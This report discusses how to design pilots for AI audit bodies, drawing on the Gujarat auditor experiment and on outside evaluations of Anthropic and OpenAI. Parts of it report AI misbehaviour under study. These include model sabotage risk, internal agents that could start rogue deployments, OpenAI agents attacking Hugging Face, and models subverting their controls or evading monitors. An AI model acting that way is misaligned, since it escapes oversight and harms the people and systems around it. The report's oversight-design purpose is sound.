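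The skill of the participating institutions mattered in two large medical trials in the 1990s, which tested an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled, but Allcott cites later research showing that patients died significantly more often at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some of them.

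Volunteering could distort the invented pilot's results in more than one direction. If the volunteers keep tidier records than other developers, the auditors will get documents faster and need fewer hours than they will in wider deployment. The effect on behaviour could also look too small because, as Allcott points out, organisations open to new programmes may already have other good ones, which leaves less for the new programme to improve. An audit might change much less at a developer with a strong safety team than at one with none.

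The best remedy is to choose participants at random. Allcott compared predictions from randomly chosen Opower sites with predictions from sites in the order they had joined. With random choice, a fairly small number of sites gave a good estimate of the average over all 111. When sites were added in the order they had joined, the estimate stayed too high until almost every site was included.

The audit body could list all 32 small developers, draw four by lot, and invite them. If one refuses, the organisers draw another and record the refusal. They need this record because if many developers refuse, the sample is again made up of volunteers. The evaluators of a large American job-training programme had hoped to select sites at random, but had to approach 200 before 16 agreed. If the audit body needs 20 invitations to recruit four small developers, its cost and detection figures will come from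 unusually willing companies. It will also have learned that a voluntary scheme would leave out most small developers.

The organisers might still want six of the ten participants to be large developers, although a proportionate sample would include only two. Large developers may pose most of the danger, and a pilot with only two would reveal little about auditing them. If the organisers do include six, they should report the results for large and small developers separately.

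### An experiment on the auditors themselves

A pilot can also assign auditors to companies at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in a trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial provides the best experimental evidence on how an audit institution's design affects its honesty.

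From 1996, a court order required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. To prevent abuse, the rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed a false report could lose its licence.

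These rules did not work. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, so the researchers did not depend on volunteers. They put about half of the plants under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Four things changed under the new system:

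- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the probability of a re-check but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

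Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced re-checks at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For particles, 73% of auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. An AI audit body could look for the same pattern in its own data, such as most developers scoring just above a pass mark.

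The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit. The improvement was not simply due to firms that were more honest joining the new system. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules.

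About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed plants in both groups and found that average pollution was also lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

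The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the dirtiest plants. An AI pilot without penalties could easily improve the audits and show no change in developers' behaviour.

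The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the new system had no group without the bonus that year for comparison. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody re-checked them, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again may stay lenient despite re-checks. Anyone who wants to rely on these results should probably copy all four changes, although AI companies may not agree to have their evaluators paid from a central pool.

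The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they stress that the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effect might weaken after two years, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. They suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where auditors need a long time to understand a client. This applies to AI companies, whose training systems are much harder to learn than the layout of a textile plant.

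Re-checks would be useful in the invented pilot alongside the seeded defects. A second team could repeat a random 20% of the work in every audit, which would add about 600 hours to the planned 3,000 if it worked at the same speed. Unlike seeded defects, re-checks can reveal that an auditor skipped an interview or misreported a real record. However, if both teams have the same training, they may overlook the same things, and their agreement would be misleading.

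### Staggered entry by lot

The Gujarat researchers were able to leave half of the plants under the old system for two years. The invented audit body has only 40 developers and aims to audit all of them eventually, so a permanent comparison group would defeat its purpose. With staggered entry, it would audit every developer and use a lottery to decide when.

The audit body divides the 40 developers into four cohorts of ten. It draws large and small developers separately, so each cohort has two large and eight small developers. A new cohort enters every six months.

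| Period | Developers already in the scheme | Developers still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 10 | 30 |
| Months 7–12 | 20 | 20 |
| Months 13–18 | 30 | 10 |
| Months 19–24 | 40 | 0 |

Each cohort's first audit takes 2,000 hours, so the workload is even except for repeat audits. During the first 18 months, the audit body can compare developers inside the scheme with those still waiting on the same date, which helps separate the effect of the audits from other changes in a fast-moving field. For example, if a serious accident in month 5 made every developer more careful, an audit body that only compared the first cohort before and after its audits would credit the audits with the improvement. Comparing that cohort with the developers still waiting would help it avoid this mistake, because they would have become more careful too.

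The lottery is essential because the groups would differ for reasons unrelated to the audits if developers or the regulator chose the dates. Developers with the best records might choose to go first, and the regulator might start with the most dangerous developers.

The audit body must also measure the developers that are waiting, or it will have nothing to compare. In the invented plan, a separate team checks the same 20 safety procedures at every developer at the end of each period. These checks may also change behaviour. Duflo and colleagues saw signs of this in Gujarat, where auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent re-check.

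Developers in the last cohort also know they will be audited, so they may improve early or apply what they learn from published reports on the first cohort. Either would make the audits look less effective than they are. The auditors will also gain experience, so the first cohort will get worse audits than the last. A fair comparison therefore needs results by cohort and by period, and it helps if the audit body doesn't overhaul its procedure during the pilot.

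If nothing can stop the later cohorts from entering, this design is a phase-in, though a more informative one than usual. A stage gate after the first six months would make the first cohort a pilot. That pilot would need 2,000 hours instead of the 3,000 needed for the ten volunteers, and its mix of developers would match the population. But the audit body would need legal power to include unwilling developers.

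A pilot with volunteers can use the same method on a smaller scale. The audit body draws three of the six large developers and two of the four small ones for audits in the first half of the year. The others wait until the second half. All ten still get their audit, and after six months the audit body can compare the five audited developers with the five still waiting.

### What a comparison of six companies can show

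This comparison is fair, but the groups are tiny. Suppose that after six months the three audited large developers have 2, 3 and 4 lapses in the 20 safety procedures, and the three still waiting for an audit have 6, 7 and 9. That is about as clear a result as six companies could give, since every audited developer has fewer lapses than every unaudited one, and the average number of lapses is less than half as high.

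The standard way to check whether luck could explain it is to suppose that the audits had no effect at all. Each company would then have had the same number of lapses whichever group it was in, and only the lottery would have put the three best companies together. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 720 / 36 = 20

All 20 splits are equally likely, and one of them puts the companies with 2, 3 and 4 lapses in the audited group. So even if the audits did nothing, there was a 1 in 20 chance of a result this good. This probability is the one-sided p-value, and 0.05 is the smallest this design can produce. The two-sided value, which also counts an equally extreme result in the opposite direction, is 0.10. Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05, so a pilot that splits six companies this way cannot meet that standard even if the audits work perfectly.

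A single exception makes the result much weaker. If the audited companies had 2, 3 and 6 lapses and the others had 4, 7 and 9, two of the 20 possible draws would give the audited group a total that low or lower, so the p-value would be 0.10.

Other designs allow more draws. If the four small developers also split two and two, there are 6 ways to divide them and 20 × 6 = 120 ways to divide all ten. The smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.008, which requires the audited developers to do better than all the others in both size groups. With all eight large developers split four and four, there are 70 draws and the minimum is about 0.014. The scheme with four cohorts has 2,520 ways to place the eight large developers alone. But a low minimum only means that a convincing result is possible. With so few companies, ordinary differences between them can still hide a real effect, and waiting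 for a p-value below 0.05 could lead the government to reject audits that work.

For this reason, the plan should not make roll-out depend on whether six or ten companies show a statistically significant change in behaviour. It can put more weight on questions for which the pilot will yield more observations. For instance, to find out whether a second auditor should read every file, the audit body could plant the 50 defects in 50 separate files and randomly choose 25 of those files for a second reading. If the auditors found 21 of the 25 defects in files with two readers and 14 of the 25 in files with one, a gap at least that large in favour of two readers would arise only about 3% of the time if the second reading made no difference. That would be reasonable evidence for paying a second reader, even though ten companies are too few to show whether audits make developers safer.

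## Agreeing access and publication terms inside AI companies

The test plan for the invented audit body assumes that auditors can request any record, plant defects in a developer's files and publish how many they found. A developer that volunteers for a pilot can refuse all of this. Without a law behind them, auditors can see and publish only what the developer has agreed to, so the contract signed before the pilot limits what they can find.

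Suppose the organisers plant the 50 defects in 50 separate files, and the contracts let developers withhold files that contain trade secrets. The developers withhold 10 of the 50. The auditors find 32 of the 40 defects in the remaining files, or 80%. But 32 out of 50 is only 64%, which is below the pass mark of 35 defects. The count mixes two quantities:

share found = share of files auditors can see × share of visible defects they find = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

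Better training could raise the second number, but even perfect auditors could find no more than 40 defects under this contract. The plan should specify in advance whether a defect in a withheld file counts as a miss, and the results should include both shares.

AI companies and outside evaluators have been negotiating access and publication terms since 2025. METR has been involved in most of the published cases, and its terms have improved, though not steadily.

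### Reviews of a company's own report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed it. METR received material that the public did not, including an unredacted draft of a review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind the company's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, but METR could not publish the answers.

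The checklist puts someone at the company on record, which may discourage careless claims. It offers little protection against a company willing to lie, and METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again worked from an unredacted copy, and its published review discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

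METR's May 2026 review was more critical. It covered the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

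METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An overseer that reported only whether it agreed with the company's conclusion would have hidden the problem. If the next model were more dangerous, METR would need good evidence from the company.

METR published two versions of this review. The first describes Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first version, which is also more useful for judging METR because it records what the reviewers noticed before Anthropic could correct it. The miscounted survey answer tested the reviewers as a seeded defect would, though nobody had planted it. If the contract had allowed METR to publish only a review of the corrected text,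 readers would have seen fewer problems and might have concluded that the review had achieved little.

When a reviewer assesses a company's report, the company still chooses the subject. For example, Anthropic made no claims about Claude Mythos Preview in its section, so METR's review did not cover that model.

### One pilot with four companies

METR chose the subject itself in its pilot of February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The pilot had four steps, as METR describes it:

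1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers. It also supplied non-public information on the models' capabilities, on how it used and monitored AI internally, and on the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
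4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR shared a draft with them as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions in response to comments. METR saw these terms as a clear improvement on earlier contracts, which required it to submit some reports for approval. But in June, about five weeks after the pilot report came out, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. A company that accepts good terms for a pilot may not accept them for its next model release.

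METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". One reason was that a company could leave the pilot for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

This can distort the results badly. Suppose the invented audit body offers silent exit to its ten volunteers, and three of them have serious problems. If two of those three leave, the published report will cover eight developers, one of which has a serious problem. Readers will see a rate of 12.5% when the true rate was 30%. However good the audits were, the published rate will be wrong even for the pilot's own participants.

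The audit body could reduce the damage from letting companies leave quietly by publishing how many joined and how many left, without names. This works better with ten participants than with four, because outsiders can more easily guess who left a small group. The option to leave quietly also has a benefit, since some companies might refuse to join without it. It may have done no harm in METR's pilot. All four companies that the report lists as participants stayed in, although the same terms would have concealed a fifth that left.

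The redaction terms also relied on METR's judgement. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. In its redaction statement, METR said that nothing important was missing apart from the exceptions noted in the report. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. Such a statement is useful to readers who already trust the assessor, but sceptics have no way to check it.

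METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies made it more lenient, affecting both the offer of silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for its evaluation work, although companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they meter use. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly under a package of reforms that included pay from a central pool. A central pool would not solve METR's problem, because an evaluator that takes no money still depends on the company for future access. A legal right of access would help more.

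### More access and more redaction at Anthropic

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The company shared data on training and computing power, shared results from unreleased models, and let METR interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

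The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, even with this access, METR knew the new models only by codenames such as "Model 2" and understood that Anthropic used different ones internally. This is harmless if the evaluators trust the company's list of models, but an auditor comparing that list with computing records, as the invented test plan requires, would need the internal names.

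The contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's general conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It struggled to describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

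The redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR had seen no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Redaction is especially harmful in such a case, because other experts who might have interpreted the data differently cannot see it.

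Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show competitors how to achieve it, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

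This argument is reasonable, since an auditor should not publish a method for building dangerous models faster. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could make the same argument, and the public could not tell the difference. METR conceded that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The company could let a second group of experts see everything and publish only whether they agree with the first group. In the invented pilot, the team that repeats a random 20% of the work could do this at no extra cost.

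The redaction was heavier because METR was seeing more sensitive material, so it does not show that Anthropic had become more secretive since the spring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, drew on the same access and could describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions. An audit body that measured openness by the share of evidence it could publish would favour developers that had shown it very little. Audit bodies should instead record what the auditors saw separately from what the public saw.

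### The promise of employee-like access

Access to records is of limited use without time to read them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack. They initially had two days on site, and later invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the output of these agents was often wrong or overconfident.

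For evaluators, the Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for working inside companies over a longer period. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company is using it. Safety also depends heavily on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and evaluators cannot test either by sending questions to a finished model.

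In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

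Evaluators published their own proposals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This makes it easier to specify what access an assessment needs. For instance, evaluators would need records of internal use to test the claim that a model never tried to subvert its controls during that use. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. METR proposed in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

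Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, for its own programme. The two companies had announced a business partnership in December 2025, which is an obvious reason to question Accenture's independence. Anthropic's request that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate does not rule out a consulting firm that earns money by helping clients use that company's models. METR's assessment at Anthropic was a separate project that began well before the September pledge, according to McCandlish.

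### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. All four organisations would work on the alignment of OpenAI's models or on its safeguards, but on different terms.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers many kinds of evidence. The team can see relevant code, datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. It can also send questions to intermediate versions of a model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access is limited to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because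 the information is unfavourable.

Six people working full time for four months work about 3,800 hours in total, almost ten times the 400 hours that the hypothetical audit body spends on a large developer. Apollo's results therefore probably depend more on its access than on the size of its team.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Before publishing anything important that an employee says, Apollo must either establish it independently or get a formal attestation, in which OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in another issue of his newsletter, thezvi.

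The attestation rule sensibly guards against relying on one employee's remark, which may be mistaken or out of date. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard when it asks for confirmation, and if only a few employees have permission to talk to Apollo, OpenAI can probably work out who said it. The rule would be safer if Apollo first looked for the same fact in the records and asked for attestation only when that failed.

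METR will look for misbehaviour by a model during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not yet settled its scope.

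Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its staff get a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, along with selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs, and they can request more. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The public report cannot include anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

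Under that last restriction, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed a serious problem in an unreleased model, the committee would learn about it but the public would not, even if no trade secret was involved.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its role is closer to technical support than to oversight, because it will monitor training runs, help to debug them, and report its results mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. It will also publish some of what it learns.

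The table compares the four arrangements with the most detailed terms.

| | METR with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | No fee to METR | No fee to METR | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
| Scope | Risks from agents in internal use | Speed-up of AI research | Four claims about subversion | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
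| Length and exit | One month; companies could leave silently | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks; larger follow-up intended in early 2027 |
| Staff access | Company's answers to a questionnaire | Interviews | Employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; METR notes it if highly relevant | Any non-public information; METR can say whether it mattered | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say whether it mattered |
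| Publication | No company approval; one week's notice | Conclusions, plus a table of missing evidence | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot report on internal-only models |

### Objections and replies

Critics mostly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Transluce itself said that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme did not meet the promise, and noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called the work with METR extremely narrow but considered the four projects a reasonable first step.

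Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who had complained about the lack of access to Slack messages, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

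Her argument about blind spots also applies to messages. An evaluator who has to request each record can only ask for what they know about or can guess. Reading staff's ordinary conversations may reveal an incident that no official document mentions. But those conversations also contain personal matters, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety, so a company has legitimate reasons not to open all of them to outsiders.

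OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The criticism could still be right, because assessors can have deep access in a few places without having any elsewhere.

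Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI considered the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that they make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after such a public promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's stated reasons for firing the three involved inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could make the remaining staff more reluctant to talk to assessors. That reluctance would make approved contacts much less useful.

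Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company often approves individual members of assessors' teams and sets different terms for each assessor. Transluce's agreement describes the approval as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are normal for people who handle sensitive material, but OpenAI could also use them to keep out a persistent critic. It would help if each assessor published how many people the company had rejected and on what general grounds.

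The prospect of being bought by an AI company could also give an assessor a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the assessor charges no fee. OpenAI, for example, reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down. Apollo bars staff from assessing an organisation in which they have a financial interest (Apollo Research), and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These measures are better at identifying an individual's shareholdings than an organisation's interest in future business.

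### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model, according to the Arabic news site Elbadil (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

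Both factual claims may be accurate, since a reinforcement learning run can be enormous and still be only one part of a model's training. But Apollo's plan also includes the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and records of a single training run cannot establish that. If OpenAI's reading prevails, Apollo could probably answer some of its questions about training but would have to report that it could not assess others.

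The dispute in this pilot shows that an agreement can specify the number of staff, the length of the project and four claims to test, and still leave the two sides with different ideas of what the assessors may see. The public learned of the disagreement early because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms of METR's June evaluation, OpenAI could have blocked a post that described a similar problem.

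### A contract for the invented pilot

To avoid such a dispute, the hypothetical audit body should attach a schedule to each contract that lists the models, dates and types of record it covers. The auditors can see everything on the list unless the developer gives a written reason for withholding it. They can also request other records, and the final report includes the number of requests the developer refused. Promising only "agreed access" would be too vague, because the two sides could end up negotiating again after the audit has begun.

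The contract also has to permit the seeded defects. At least one person at the developer must know where the defects are so that nobody acts on a false record, and that person must have no contact with the auditors. If auditors may speak only to approved employees, the developer should not be able to approve this person.

Before the audit body publishes, the developer might get 15 working days to request redactions and 30 days to fix any problems. The two periods should run at the same time, and the audit body should publish when both have ended, even if the developer hasn't finished. Otherwise the developer could delay publication indefinitely. The exception is a security flaw that outsiders could exploit, where the audit body can disclose that the flaw exists but withhold the details until the developer has fixed it.

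All ten developers should sign the same terms. If each negotiates its own, a difference in results could come from the developers' safety practices or from what their lawyers allowed the auditors to see. OpenAI's programme has a similar problem because it gives Apollo four months and Transluce six weeks. If Apollo finds more, nobody will know how much of the difference is due to the extra time.

However, the audit body could deliberately vary one term, access to internal messages. Neither OpenAI nor its critics have shown how much evaluators would learn from them. The audit body could ask all ten volunteers to agree in advance to open their safety teams' messages, then use the same lottery as for staggered audits to choose five to do so. Seeded defects would be useless for this comparison, because staff do not discuss problems that exist only on paper. The audit body would have to count the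 real problems that auditors found and a second team confirmed. With only five developers in each group, the comparison would probably miss a small benefit, but it would produce a list of the problems that auditors first noticed in the messages. If that list was empty for all five developers that opened their messages, companies would have a better argument for keeping them private.

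## Running a pilot with a regulator

An evaluator working under contract sees only what the developer has agreed to show, but a regulator can demand more. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the European Commission's AI Office enter the premises of some AI providers, copy their records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms. If a provider refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the provider's average daily turnover.

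Regulators rarely get to practise such powers in a pilot. Europe's AI regulators have so far practised mostly in regulatory sandboxes, with firms that volunteered and products not yet on the market.

### How an AI Act sandbox works

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. The Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, though many documents still give the earlier date. Most countries would have struggled to meet the original deadline. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, reports that in August 2025 only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans.

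The European Commission also has to adopt detailed rules for running the sandboxes. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), was still commenting on it the following March. Some of the details below come from this draft and could change.

A firm first applies to the national authority. According to Blue Note Logic's *Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authority has three months to decide, and the sandbox must be open to anyone who meets transparent and fair criteria. Under the draft, the product can't already be on the market unless the firm is about to change it substantially. The authority considers why the firm needs a sandbox, how much regulators could learn from the case, whether it serves the public interest, and how mature and innovative the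 product is. Small and medium-sized firms have priority and normally pay nothing. Rejected applicants can appeal.

The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan that sets out an end date, the project's aims and the legal requirements they will examine. If the firm wants to test the product in real-world conditions, the plan must cover that too. The firm identifies any confidential information in the plan, and the draft lets the authority disclose the rest by default. By contrast, AI companies' terms with evaluators usually let the company redact anything that isn't already public.

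While the firm develops or tests its product, the authority helps it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and check whether its countermeasures work. The authority can suspend the project if the firm breaks the plan or if nobody can find a way to reduce a serious risk.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. The amended text of Article 57, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Measures in Support of Innovation*, lets firms use this report as evidence when they later have to prove that the product complies with the Act. But under the draft, leaving a sandbox doesn't amount to approval. The draft also allows the authority to publish the full report only if the firm agrees, though it can publish key findings that are not confidential.

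If a participating firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act, according to the text of the Act published by activeMind.legal. The firm remains liable for any damage its experiment does to other people. FARI, a Brussels research institute, notes that the Act does not explicitly allow exemptions from its requirements, so participants' flexibility comes from this limit on fines.

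The protection gives firms a reason to be open about problems they might hide from an inspector, so a regulator may learn more about the technology in a sandbox than in an ordinary inspection. But a regulator that finds many problems in a sandbox because firms point them out may find far fewer at a firm that fears a fine.

### Germany's simulation

In May 2025, before Germany was required to run an AI Act sandbox, three of its authorities started a seven-month project to simulate one. They were the Bundesnetzagentur (the federal regulator of telecommunications and energy networks), the federal data protection commissioner, and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The project used real companies and products but simulated the legal framework, because the sandbox rules did not yet apply and the German law that would put the Bundesnetzagentur in charge was still a draft.

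Two medical device companies took part, and their sandbox period lasted about five months. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, the authorities drew up a schedule for each case, which served as the sandbox plan. They met regularly to discuss their experiences, consulted outside specialists, and gave each company an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap. The main legal issues were overlaps between the AI Act, the EU's medical device rules and its data protection law.

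The authorities did not test either product technically. Both were at an early stage of development, and neither company had test data that complied with the law. The pilot therefore left untried a large part of what a sandbox is meant to do. It was still better to discover this in a simulation with two companies than in the first year of a national sandbox with a long waiting list.

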